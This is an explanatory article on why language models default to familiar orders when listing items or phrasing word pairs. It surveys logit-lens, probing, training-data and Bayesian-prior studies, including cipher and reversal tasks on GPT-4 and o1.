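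Prefilling removes much of this opportunity because the answer has already begun. Schrader and colleagues' results are therefore most informative about models that answer immediately. They also don't measure default-order bias directly, because the prompt never asked for an unusual order, such as listing the states from last to first.

### Reading a prediction before it is finished

To find out why the start matters, Schrader and colleagues looked inside Gemma-3 12B, which processes text in 48 successive layers. At each position in the text, every layer produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state. A final step converts the last layer's hidden state into scores for the next token.

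The logit lens applies that final step early. It shows which token the model would pick if processing stopped at a given layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the basic calculation as a single multiplication:

scores at layer ℓ = W × h(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, and W is the matrix that the model uses in its final step. Schrader and colleagues rescaled the hidden state first, as the model does at the end.

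They then ranked the whole vocabulary by score and looked up the first token of each element. This gave them a rank among all tokens, which shows whether Bavaria is a serious candidate yet, and a rank among the elements, which shows whether it is ahead of Berlin. They compared the ranking of the elements with the canonical order using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau:

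ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of elements and d is the difference between an element's positions in the two orders. Suppose a list of planets starts with Mercury and the lens ranks the other seven as Venus, Mars, Saturn, Uranus, Earth, Neptune, Jupiter. Earth and Jupiter are each three places off, Saturn and Uranus two, and Mars and Neptune one. The squares add up to 28, so ρ = 1 − 168/336 = 0.5.

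### Retrieve, sort, select

Schrader and colleagues propose that a model lists a set by repeating three steps for each new element. If a list of the German states starts with Baden-Württemberg, the scores of the other 15 states first rise (retrieval). Later layers then adjust these scores so that states early in the alphabet tend to score higher (sorting). At the end, Bavaria has the highest score and becomes the next element (selection).

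The evidence for retrieval comes mainly from the list of planets. After "Mercury", the names of the other seven planets began to rise towards the top of the model's vocabulary ranking at around layer 20.

For sorting, Schrader and colleagues averaged the correlation over 12 sets, including the German states. Up to about layer 25 or 30, the average was nearly the same whichever element started the list. From layer 30 on, it reached about 0.5 when the list began with the first element, and it was lower the later the starting element came in the canonical order. When the list began with the last element, such as Neptune, the ranking lost most of its structure but didn't clearly reverse.

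A correlation of 0.5 means the list is only partly sorted. In the invented example above, Venus comes first but Jupiter comes last. The model could also produce these readings without a separate sorting step. In text that lists the states alphabetically, Bavaria and Berlin come soon after Baden-Württemberg, and Thuringia comes much later. A model that has learned this would give the nearer states higher scores, and the lens would show a roughly alphabetical ranking. "Sort" fairly describes how the scores change, but nobody has shown that the model sorts as a distinct operation.

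Schrader and colleagues also tracked the scores through a whole list, using the 34 drivers who have won the Formula 1 world championship. When the list began with Giuseppe Farina, the first champion, the model named the others mostly in chronological order. When it began with Max Verstappen, the most recent one, the model followed neither chronological nor reverse order and named fewer drivers. The model left some drivers out even when the list began with Farina. Three of these ranked high among the candidates, especially early in the list, but never first.

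The same thing may happen to Bremen. A model listing the states alphabetically is most likely to add Bremen straight after Brandenburg. If the shuffled start already contains Brandenburg followed by other states, that position is taken before the model adds anything, and some other state may score higher than Bremen at every later step. This is a guess, since Schrader and colleagues mention Bremen only as an example and don't trace its scores.

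### How much the lens can show

The lens is easy to overinterpret. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may not rank first in later layers, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out, and information the model relies on may never appear as a high-ranking token. The method is also purely observational. Showing that the arrangement in the later layers causes the output order would require changing that arrangement and seeing whether the list changes.

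Readings from early layers are especially unreliable because the final step is meant for hidden states from the last layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the lens's top-ranked tokens at early layers were mostly uncommon ones, probably because it couldn't decode those layers properly. Even if the German states don't show up at layer 5, they may still be represented there in a form the lens can't read.

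Looking up only the first token also makes some names impossible to tell apart. Saxony and Saxony-Anhalt share a first token, so when that token scores high, either could be the candidate. Schrader and colleagues mostly chose sets whose members are easier to distinguish, but they acknowledge that some overlaps remain.

A list can have more than one canonical order, so the one used for comparison is also a choice. For example, Lower Saxony comes before Mecklenburg-Vorpommern in an English alphabetical list but after it in a German one, where it is called Niedersachsen. A low correlation with the chosen order could therefore mean that the model has no fixed order or that it uses a different one. All the layer readings come from Gemma-3 12B, so the layer numbers may not apply to other models.

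An earlier study of two other models supports the retrieval explanation. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. From the middle layers on, both models raised the scores of all three answers, including any they had already given. From about layer 28 of 32, they lowered the scores of the answers already given, which prevents repetition.

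Yan and Jia also used the logit lens, but they intervened in the models too, by disrupting the tokens for the country or for the earlier answers. They then restored parts of the model's internal state and measured how far the next answer recovered. Restoring the right part changed the probability of that answer by up to about 0.55, so both the subject and the earlier answers affect what comes next. The earlier answers helped raise the scores of new ones, so a strange set of starting elements could plausibly interfere with recall. However, Yan and Jia analyzed only correct lists of three and didn't test their order.

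### Lists that have no canonical order

Models arrange lists in habitual ways even when no standard list exists. In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the models named them in clusters, for example several sea animals and then several pets.

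Leckie and colleagues used a different lens, fitted to each model, and found signs that a model was about to switch groups. The models became more likely to switch as fewer unnamed animals from the current group remained among the 25 strongest candidates. Words for the next group, such as "water", also became more active before the switch. Leckie and colleagues could also make a model switch to a chosen group by altering its hidden states accordingly, so these signals have some causal effect.

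Here the order seems to develop item by item, from whichever candidates are strongest at the time. This makes it more plausible that the model could list all 16 states alphabetically without sorting them first.

Models also list items in a more regular order than people do. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) examined lists of animals from 82 people and from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The people covered a wider range of animals and made bigger, less predictable jumps in meaning from one animal to the next. Changing the temperature brought the models closer to people on some measures, but no setting matched people on all of them.

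### Building a database from a model's memory

Omissions matter most to people who use models as a source of structured facts. A knowledge base stores facts as triples, such as "Bremen – is a state of – Germany". *GPTKB v1.5* contains 100 million triples extracted from GPT-4.1 for $14,000. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) is an open-source tool that lets anyone build such a knowledge base on any topic.

A missing triple doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. The absent Formula 1 champions were strong candidates. Puzzles with several correct solutions show a similar gap between the answers models usually give and those they can give. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave three models puzzles with six solutions each. The least common solution made up 4% to 10% of the answers on average, but the models found it at least 95% of the time when extra clues ruled out the other five.

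Completing a partial list by giving the model the known members and letting it continue is risky if those members are in random order. Every Gemma-3 model scored higher when it wrote the whole list itself than when its reply began with shuffled members. A database builder who knows nine German states would probably do better to ask for all 16 and merge the two lists. But Schrader and colleagues tested only lists begun in the model's reply, so naming known states in the question, as in "Besides Bavaria, what other states are there?", might work better than their figures suggest.

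Models may recall long lists better when asked for them in smaller, ordered parts. In *REAP*, Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026) asked Mistral-Small-24B for award winners using one general query, four queries for successive periods and one for less prominent or non-Western winners. On ten awards, this gave an F1 of 0.25, compared with 0.00 for a single query. Chronology may not explain all of the improvement, because six queries also give the model more chances and more room to answer. Formatting errors could also have contributed to the suspiciously low score of zero.

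Merging several complete runs is another option. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) found that this made small knowledge bases considerably more stable.

It also helps to ask about candidates one at a time. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models had F1 scores ranging from 0.26 for the smallest model to 0.48 for the largest when they listed the words that fit, and from 0.60 to 0.77 when they judged each word separately. These lists have no canonical order and every candidate was in the prompt, so an unfamiliar starting point can't be the only reason models omit items. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1 almost closed the gap between listing and judging on this task.

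Reviewing the finished list is less useful. The models that Chen and colleagues tested were six to seven times as likely to notice a wrong entry as a missing one. A reviewer can see a wrong entry such as Prussia on the page, but has to think of Bremen to notice that it is missing. Asking about candidates one at a time therefore works best when the candidates come from another source, such as an official register or another model.

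## Where order preferences come from: the word orders of the training text

The obvious explanation for default orders is that models learn them from text. This is hard to test on full sentences, because rearranging the words also changes the grammar and often the meaning. Pairs such as "men and women", which linguists call binomials, are easier to test. "Women and men" uses the same words, is just as grammatical and means the same thing, but is less common in writing. If a model prefers one version, meaning only that it gives that version a higher probability, grammar can't be the reason.

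In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared such preferences with counts from large collections of web text. They took 75 common English pairs and found equivalents in seven other languages, for a total of 600. They tested six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

### From counts to preferences

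For each pair, the corpus share is the proportion of uses that have word A first:

corpus share = (n_AB + 0.5) ÷ (n_AB + n_BA + 1)

Here n_AB is the number of times A comes first and n_BA the number of times B does. The added constants make the result less extreme when there are few examples. A pair that occurs only three times, always in the same order, gets 0.875 instead of 1.

To get the model's preference, Yang and colleagues added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each version, giving two scores, s_AB and s_BA. The sigmoid function turns the gap between them into a share:

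model share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_AB − s_BA))

This is the probability of one order divided by the combined probability of both, so it can be compared directly with the corpus share.

Suppose a corpus has 900 uses of one order and 100 of the other. The corpus share of the more common order is 900.5 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.90. If the model's score for that order is higher by 4, the model share is 0.98. The model favors the more common order too strongly, making it about 55 times as probable as the other when it is only nine times as frequent in the corpus. A score gap of about 2.2 would have matched the corpus.

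### Direction and strength

On average, the six models preferred the more common order in 73% to 79% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. This rate was highest in Chinese (89% to 94%) and lowest in Arabic (62% to 69%). The model share was off by an average of 0.19 to 0.24, a large error on a scale from 0 to 1.

Yang and colleagues also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the corpus's shares of the two orders and the model's. This measure compares each set of shares with the average of the two sets. A lower figure means a closer match, and zero means the shares are identical.

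| Language | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.077 | 0.072 | 0.062 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.106 |
| German | 0.128 | 0.098 | 0.103 | 0.080 | 0.149 | 0.151 |
| Russian | 0.121 | 0.108 | 0.124 | 0.100 | 0.134 | 0.148 |
| Indonesian | 0.132 | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.088 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| Arabic | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.178 | 0.166 |
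| Turkish | 0.139 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.074 | 0.118 | 0.105 |
| Japanese | 0.069 | 0.045 | 0.082 | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Chinese | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.039 |
| Average | 0.109 | 0.088 | 0.102 | 0.076 | 0.116 | 0.113 |

With natural logarithms, the pair with shares of 0.90 and 0.98 has a divergence of about 0.02. A model with no preference between the pair's two orders would have a divergence of about 0.10, close to the averages in the table.

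The models did well in Chinese and Japanese partly because many of the pairs nearly always have the same order in these languages, so a model that strongly prefers the right order also gets the strength of the preference about right. English pairs are more evenly split between the two orders, but the models still came fairly close. In Indonesian and Turkish, the models often preferred the right order but with the wrong strength, while in Russian and Arabic they often got both wrong.

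Yang and colleagues' comparison of preference strength can't show whether models generally exaggerate the order preferences in written text. They put each pair after four different openings and pooled the results, but only one opening, "The phrase goes:", is neutral. The others are "The more common way to say it is:", "People always say:" and a sentence that asks for the conventional order. If people use an order 90% of the time, it is always the right answer to "The more common way to say it is:", so a model share of 0.98 would be reasonable. The average error also doesn't distinguish preferences that are too strong from those that are too weak.

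The evidence that models learn direction from text is better. Llama-3.1-8B's preferences in a given language usually correlated most strongly with the corpus of that language. The concepts were the same in all eight languages, so the model must have learned something about how each language orders them. Its preferences also correlated substantially with the other corpora, which is less surprising because the languages share some ordering habits.

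None of these corpora is the models' training data, and web text varies in genre and topic. The pairs also started from an English list, so expressions that are conventional only in Turkish or Arabic are probably missing.

### Preference strength inside a model

A model might contain information about how strong a convention is without expressing it accurately in its probabilities. To look for such information, Yang and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-4B. A probe is a small separate program that is trained to predict some property from a model's internal numbers. These probes used a weighted sum of those numbers to predict a convention's strength, defined as the distance between its corpus share and 0.5. Corpus shares of 0.90 and 0.10 therefore both have a strength of 0.40.

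They tested each probe on concepts it hadn't encountered in training, in any language. The best one had a rank correlation of 0.576 with the true strengths, at layer 14 of 36. Another probe at the same layer reached 0.522 using only about 12 of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state. For this smaller version, the correlation was 0.37 at the first layer, stayed near 0.5 through much of the middle and later layers, and fell to 0.41 at the last layer. Preference strength is therefore easiest to read in the middle-to-late layers, but a good part of the signal is already present at the first layer.

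Some of that signal may come from the language rather than the individual pairs. Chinese and Japanese pairs tend to have very strong preferences, and the probes were trained on all eight languages together, so a probe that only identified the language could make fairly good predictions. Separate correlations within each language would show whether this happened.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses, so Yang and colleagues tried steering, which means changing the hidden states while the model runs. They turned the probe's weights into a direction, added a multiple of it at layer 14 and recalculated the probabilities. Large positive multiples weakened the preferences, making very probable orders less probable and improbable ones more probable. Russian and Indonesian changed the most, while many Chinese and Japanese preferences were too extreme to move much.

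For "men and women", however, negative changes also weakened the model's preference, including in Turkish, where it had favored "women and men". If the direction represented only preference strength, changes one way should strengthen preferences and changes the other way should weaken them. Disturbing the hidden states might weaken preferences whatever the direction. Yang and colleagues don't report a comparison with changes of the same size in random directions, so the experiment shows that changes at this layer affect order, but not that they act on a specific representation of preference strength.

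### Remembered pairs or general habits

Training text could produce an order preference in two ways. A model could learn the order of each pair separately, because "bread and butter" occurs much more often than "butter and bread". Or it could learn general tendencies, such as putting short words before long ones, and apply them to any pair. People do both. In *Modeling idiosyncratic preferences*, Morgan and Levy (2015) found that more frequent pairs have more fixed orders, which is consistent with people remembering the common ones individually.

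Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, tested which explanation fits language models better, using 594 English word pairs and eight models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Llama-3 70B. Each pair had two scores between 0 and 1. The observed preference was the share of the pair's uses in Google's n-gram counts that were in alphabetical order. The abstract preference was a prediction based on general tendencies of sound and meaning, without using the pair's frequency.

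They then fitted a regression, an equation that estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same:

score gap = a + b₁ × observed preference + b₂ × abstract preference + b₃ × frequency + two interaction terms

The score gap is the log-probability of the alphabetical order minus that of the other order. The interaction terms let the effect of each kind of preference depend on how frequent the pair is.

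For Llama-3 70B, b₁ was 5.0. At average frequency, the gap is therefore 5 larger for a pair that always appears in alphabetical order in the corpus than for one that never does, which multiplies the odds of the alphabetical order by about 150. The coefficient for abstract preference, b₂, was only 0.1, with a 95% interval from −0.63 to 0.85. None of the eight models showed a clear effect of abstract preference, and in seven of them the observed preference mattered more for frequent pairs.

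This is good evidence that the frequency of each order matters most for familiar pairs, but weaker evidence that models have no general ordering habits. For Llama-2 7B, the interval for b₂ ran from −0.40 to 2.91, so a sizeable effect remains possible. More importantly, a model may have learned a general tendency that has little effect on pairs it saw many times in training. Houghton and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish such a model from one that never learned the tendency. Even "alibis and excuses", one of their rare examples, has probably appeared repeatedly in the training text of a large model.

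They also found an abstract effect in a quantized copy of Llama-2 13B, but excluded it because the copy was clearly faulty. It slightly preferred "error and trial" to "trial and error" and answered a question about a dream house by repeating "a big, old house" over and over. The original model had normal preferences, so bad quantization can evidently distort word order, but one faulty copy is not a reason to distrust every quantized model.

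### Orders that a model has not seen

A fairer test of general habits needs combinations that are new to the model. *Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024) does this with adjectives. English speakers generally prefer "large wooden box" to "wooden large box", although the second isn't strictly wrong. The Pythia models were useful here because their training text, the Pile, is public, as are many versions saved partway through training.

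Jumelet and colleagues took 9,396 phrases with two adjectives and compared the original order of the adjectives with the reverse. Given the earlier part of the sentence, the smallest Pythia model preferred the original order in 85% of cases and the largest in about 92%. Choosing whichever order was more common in the Pile, the models' training text, gave the original order 86.8% of the time, nearly as often as the models did.

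But only 39 of the adjective pairs never occurred in the Pile, too few to test properly. Jumelet and colleagues therefore used versions of the models saved during training and checked which pairs had already appeared in the training text at each point. On pairs that had not yet appeared, the models preferred the natural order up to about 85% of the time. They can't have memorized those orders, so they must have generalized from other phrases. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell later in training, probably because those that remained were unusually difficult.

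Adding the words that came before the adjectives in the same sentence changed the largest model's preference from the wrong order to the right one in 6.5% of cases. So the default order depends on the surrounding text as well as on the items being ordered.

Each adjective's individual frequency predicted the order only 55% of the time. Individual frequency seems to matter more for names. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), a team led by Yuan He at Oxford tested models on facts that are equally true in either direction. Ai2's *Olmo and equivalent facts* (2025) illustrates them with Diego Maradona and his less famous brother Raúl. Models were more likely to accept such a statement when the more common name came first. The gap correlated with how often the names appeared in the training text of OLMo, Ai2's open model, and mostly disappeared when both names were common. This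 evidence is only correlational, and it concerns which statements a model accepts rather than what it writes.

### Changing the training text

Removing an order from the training text and then training a new model gives stronger evidence about causes. In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) did this for the order of words before a noun. In English, words like *these* come before numbers, and numbers come before adjectives, as in "these two fluffy dogs". They split up phrases that combined these kinds of words in 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. For example, a sentence about "these two dogs" would become one about "these dogs" and another about "two dogs".

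One study trained models of three sizes, with 52, 110 and 350 million parameters, five times each, and compared the probabilities they gave to the usual and swapped orders of 150 phrases. The models gave the usual order the higher probability in 76%, 73% and 70% of cases respectively. For the smallest model, the average score gap was 1.12, which makes the usual order about three times as probable.

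The models' preference was strongest when a demonstrative such as *these* was combined with a number (80% to 94%) and weakest when it was combined with an adjective. People learning artificial languages share the preference, but theirs is typically strongest for a demonstrative with an adjective.

It isn't clear what the models generalized from. One theory is that words closely associated with a noun stand next to it. *Fluffy* has a stronger connection to *dogs* than *two* does, because *two* goes with almost anything. But when Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld measured these associations in the training text, the associations predicted the models' preferences only 52% to 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Or the models may have treated *these* like *the*. The filter didn't count *the* as one of the words to separate, so phrases such as "the two dogs" could stay in the text. That might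 help explain the order of *these two*, but not why the preference was so much weaker for *these* with an adjective.

In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) both removed and reordered phrases. English speakers can say "I gave the dog a bone" or "I gave a bone to the dog", and they usually put the shorter phrase first. For example, "She gave it to the boy who signed up for class" is much better than "She gave the boy who signed up for class it".

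They trained small models, based on a 125-million-parameter design, on about 88 million words. For each model, they measured the correlation between the recipient's relative length and the model's preference for putting the recipient first. A negative correlation means that longer recipients tend to come later, as they do in ordinary English.

| What happened to the *give* sentences in training | Correlation |
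|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.43 |
| Each sentence in both orders | −0.33 |
| Removed | −0.24 |
| Removed, together with similar constructions | −0.22 |
| All in the opposite order | 0.03 |

The results support both explanations. Changing the *give* sentences weakened the preference, so direct examples matter. But about half of the preference remained without any such examples. Even reversing all of them only canceled the preference, which suggests that short-first order elsewhere in English counteracted the reversed examples.

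Yao and colleagues confirmed this by removing the *give* sentences and similar constructions from the training text, then reordering the parts of every remaining sentence by length. Models trained on short-first text still preferred to put short recipients first. Training on randomly ordered text removed the clear preference, and training on one kind of long-first text reversed it. General patterns in the training text can therefore give a model an order preference for a construction it has never seen.

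These results are compatible with those of Houghton and colleagues because the experiments tested different things. Houghton and colleagues used 594 mostly familiar pairs, and general habits may have little influence when a model can rely on remembered frequencies. The other experiments removed the advantage of familiarity. However, the models with altered training text were tiny and were trained on far less text than a modern chatbot, and none of these studies tested whether large models apply general tendencies to entirely new "A and B" pairs. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later found in *Everyone Was Right* that models' internal representations of words contain both general and word-specific information, although they didn't study word order.

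A model can probably learn a default order either from a specific phrase or from general ordering habits in its training text. "Bread and butter" is common enough to learn as a unit. The words "dock", "dog", "jump" and "water" appear together much less often, so their default order probably comes more from general habits, such as naming whoever acts before the action.

### A preference measured without an instruction

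None of these experiments prompted a model to use an unusual order. The closest case is the opening with an instruction to use the conventional order, which matches the model's preference. Pythia and the small models trained on altered text also had no post-training, so they would have been poorly suited to such a test.

If "men and women" has a score 4 higher than "women and men", an instruction to put women first would have to multiply the relative odds of "women and men" by more than 55 to make it the more probable order. A capable model may do this easily, because the score gap doesn't measure how much the instruction changes the odds.

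A stronger preference doesn't necessarily make a model worse at following instructions, either. In the adjective experiment, the gap between natural and swapped orders kept growing with model size, even after accuracy had leveled off. But on Ordered CommonGen, asking for a specified order helped the larger Qwen2.5 models much more than the smallest one. The models and tasks differ, but the results suggest that larger models can have stronger preferences and still be better at overriding them. Finding out when a preference outweighs an instruction requires measuring both orders with the instruction in the prompt.

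## How a strong preference outweighs an explicit instruction

A model that prefers one order can still produce another if the instruction has enough influence on its output. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, puts the preference and the instruction on the same scale. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used it to predict which tasks language models would find hard. For any prompt and output:

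log P(output | prompt) = log P(output) + log P(prompt | output) − log P(prompt)

The first term on the right is the prior, the output's probability regardless of the prompt. The second term measures fit and is higher for outputs that tend to follow prompts like this one. "Into the water off the dock jumped the dog" has a low prior, but it fits a request to mention the water first much better than the usual sentence does. The last term is the same for every output, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest.

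The usual sentence therefore wins whenever its lead in the prior is bigger than the requested sentence's lead in fit.

### A toy case

Suppose the default sentence leads the requested one by 5 nats (units of natural logarithm) in the prior, which makes it about 150 times as probable. Suppose also that the instruction gives the requested sentence an advantage of 3 nats in fit, which multiplies its relative odds by about 20. The default is still 2 nats ahead, so greedy decoding returns it. If the other 23 orders all trail the default by the same amount, the model writes the same sentence for all 24 requests, as Gemma2-2B did with the dog and the dock.

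Sampling at a temperature of 1 sometimes produces the requested sentence. With only these two sentences to choose from, its probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e²), or about 12%. A stronger instruction changes the result as follows:

| Instruction's advantage in nats | Requested sentence's final lead | Greedy decoding | Requested sentence when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | default | 0.7% |
| 3 | −2 | default | 12% |
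| 4 | −1 | default | 27% |
| 6 | +1 | requested | 73% |
| 8 | +3 | requested | 95% |

Greedy decoding never succeeds when the instruction's advantage is below 5 nats and always succeeds when it is above. With sampling, the success rate rises gradually, so it is higher than greedy decoding's below 5 nats and lower above.

These numbers are illustrative; nobody seems to have measured either term for Ordered CommonGen. The example treats a whole sentence as a single choice, while a real model picks one token at a time, and it leaves out the 22 other wrong orders. If each of those were 5 nats below the default, the 12% would drop to 11% and the 73% to 70%.

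The default's lead would also vary between requests. With greedy decoding, an instruction worth 3 nats succeeds whenever the lead is below 3 nats. So a model with an ordered coverage of 50% might follow the instruction reliably on the half of requests where its default is weak and never on the other half.

### Why the prior matters when only one answer is right

Many sentences can satisfy an Ordered CommonGen request, so a model's preferences affect which one it writes. McCoy and colleagues were more interested in tasks with a single correct answer, such as the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!".

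In principle the prior shouldn't matter here, because only one English text fits the coded message. Every other text has a fit of zero, which no prior can offset. But a trained model only approximates the fit, so several texts get a fit above zero and the prior helps determine which one the model outputs. The less a model has learned about a task, the more the prior should count.

McCoy and colleagues use the equation to describe the problem a model has to solve, without claiming that the model calculates a prior and a fit separately. They expect its mistakes to look like those of a system that did. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) defends this use of Bayesian models for systems that only roughly approximate Bayesian inference, because their deviations from it also need explaining.

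### Tests with likely and unlikely answers

The first experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 0. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site as their likely answers. To make less likely answers, they had another language model replace some words with improbable but grammatical alternatives. They then shuffled all but the first and last words of those altered sentences to get very unlikely answers. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

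Each task asked the model to recover these sentences from an altered version. In article swapping, for example, the model received text like "In box the I saw key a" and had to swap each article with the word before it. Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", so *frogs* becomes *ogsfray*. The acronym task used single words, with common words as the likely answers and rare ones as the unlikely answers. GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, was:

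| Task | Likely answer | Very unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | 97 | 53 |
| Swap articles | 83 | 2 |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83 | 28 |
| Decode rot-13 | 51 | 13 |
| Join first letters into a word | 76 | 67 |

Of these tasks, reversal is the closest to a request for a particular word order, because the prompt supplies every word and the model only has to write them in the requested order. GPT-4 nearly always succeeded when the result was a normal sentence, but failed almost half the time when it wasn't.

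In the 2024 version of the work, McCoy and colleagues added Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0. The probability of the answer had a statistically significant effect for all five models on all five tasks, except for Claude 3 on acronyms and Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, where Gemini got nothing right.

### Ruling out unusual inputs

An unlikely answer can come with an unlikely question, so a model's errors might come from difficulty processing the question. To check for this in the rot-13 task, McCoy and colleagues confirmed that the coded messages were about equally improbable whether the answers were probable or improbable. Their statistical tests also generally accounted for the probability and length of both the input and the output.

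They then ran the tasks backwards, giving the model the likely and unlikely English sentences as inputs to encode. In rot-13, GPT-4 encoded 21% of the likely sentences correctly and 11% of the unlikely, shuffled ones. The probability of the input had no significant effect on GPT-4 in reversal or Pig Latin, or in the acronym task when they varied the input words.

Article swapping is harder to interpret because its inputs and outputs contain the same words in nearly the same order, so their probabilities are correlated. Additional experiments indicated that the output's probability was the main cause, but the drop from 83% to 2% is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

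Operations that undo themselves make a useful control. Rot-13 shifts each letter 13 places in a 26-letter alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. With ordinary sentences, GPT-4 got 51% right when the output was English and 21% when the output was rot-13 text. Reversing a list is also its own inverse, and GPT-4 scored 97% when the output was a normal sentence and 86% when it was a backward one.

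That 86% doesn't quite fit the simplest version of the theory, though. A sentence written backwards is presumably about as improbable as a shuffled one, yet GPT-4 got only 53% of the shuffled ones right. The answer's probability clearly affects accuracy, but it can't be the only factor.

### Errors that move towards the usual text

If the prior causes the mistakes, the wrong answers should be more likely sentences than the right ones. To test this, McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with a similar but unlikely word, then encoded the sentence in rot-13 for the models to decode. One sentence ended with "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". In another, people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". Both GPT models wrote the more likely sentence more often than the correct one.

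GPT-4 also shifted word order toward normal English in two examples. On a reversal question, it should have answered "True, not was totally he pleased with the paintings", but it wrote "True, not was he totally pleased with the paintings", which is closer to English. On an article-swapping question, it rearranged a string of scrambled words into something resembling a sentence, although the instruction was only to move the articles. There is no count of how many ordering errors went in this direction.

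The theory also predicts that a model's output will mostly follow its prior when it can barely do the task. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common shifts in web text, but under 3% with any other shift, even though the prompt gave the shift and an example. Some of its wrong answers at rare shifts were famous quotations. It decoded a message about a university professor, encoded with a shift of 10, as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

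### Sorting words backwards

In sorting tasks, the two terms can be hard to separate. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly, but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 76% and 15%. McCoy and colleagues attribute the gap to how common each task is, since the phrase "alphabetical order" appears about 150 times as often as "reverse alphabetical order" in a large collection of web text.

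Results from sorting numbers support this explanation. Ascending and descending order are both mentioned often in the same text. GPT-4 sorted 82% of the lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so working backwards is not difficult in itself.

But reverse alphabetical lists are also rarer than alphabetical ones. A model may have learned too little about the task to recognize which output fits the instruction, or it may recognize the right output and still have too strong a preference for the familiar order. Either problem would lower accuracy in the same way. One of GPT-4's wrong answers was mostly in reverse order, with only *evergreen* and *exalted* too early, which looks more like a slip in carrying out the task than a return to alphabetical order.

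### Reasoning models

All of these models are now old. The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1. This model did much better than the earlier ones on many of the tasks, especially the rare tasks. For example, it could form acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4.

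The accuracy of OpenAI's o1 depended on how probable the answer was. On shift ciphers, it got 92% right when the answers were most probable and 47% when they were least probable. OpenAI hid the model's intermediate steps but disclosed how many tokens they took. On all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens for less probable answers.

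At first, o1 seemed to handle common and rare tasks equally well. It sorted words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order with similar accuracy, but the lists may have been too easy. When every word began with *i*, so that the model had to compare later letters, it did substantially better at alphabetical order than at the reverse.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the preference could persist in a reasoning model. The model still generates its intermediate steps token by token, so common text has an advantage there too. And if the model compares several lines of reasoning, it may favor one because its answer looks more plausible.

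There seems to be no published rerun of these tests on the reasoning models of 2026. The nearest recent studies each test something a little different:

- Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, shift ciphers made from English and from nonsense words. With a shift of 3, it decoded all 25 English texts but only 28% of the nonsense ones. With a shift of 9, the figures were 68% and 32%.
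- *CipherBank* (2025) included a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. All the models often got names wrong when decoding two of its ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so this fits a preference for probable text, but the paper attributes the errors to weak symbolic reasoning.
- Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, found that the performance of eight models dropped by over 20% when familiar probability problems were disguised. This concerns how familiar the question is and not how probable the answer is.

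Musawi and Lu attribute the decoding gap to memorization, because GPT-4o also did far better at *encoding* English than nonsense (64% against 4% with a shift of 3), even though the output is gibberish in both cases. Having seen common words in code before would help with both encoding and decoding, so part of the decoding gap may come from familiar pairs of words and codes.

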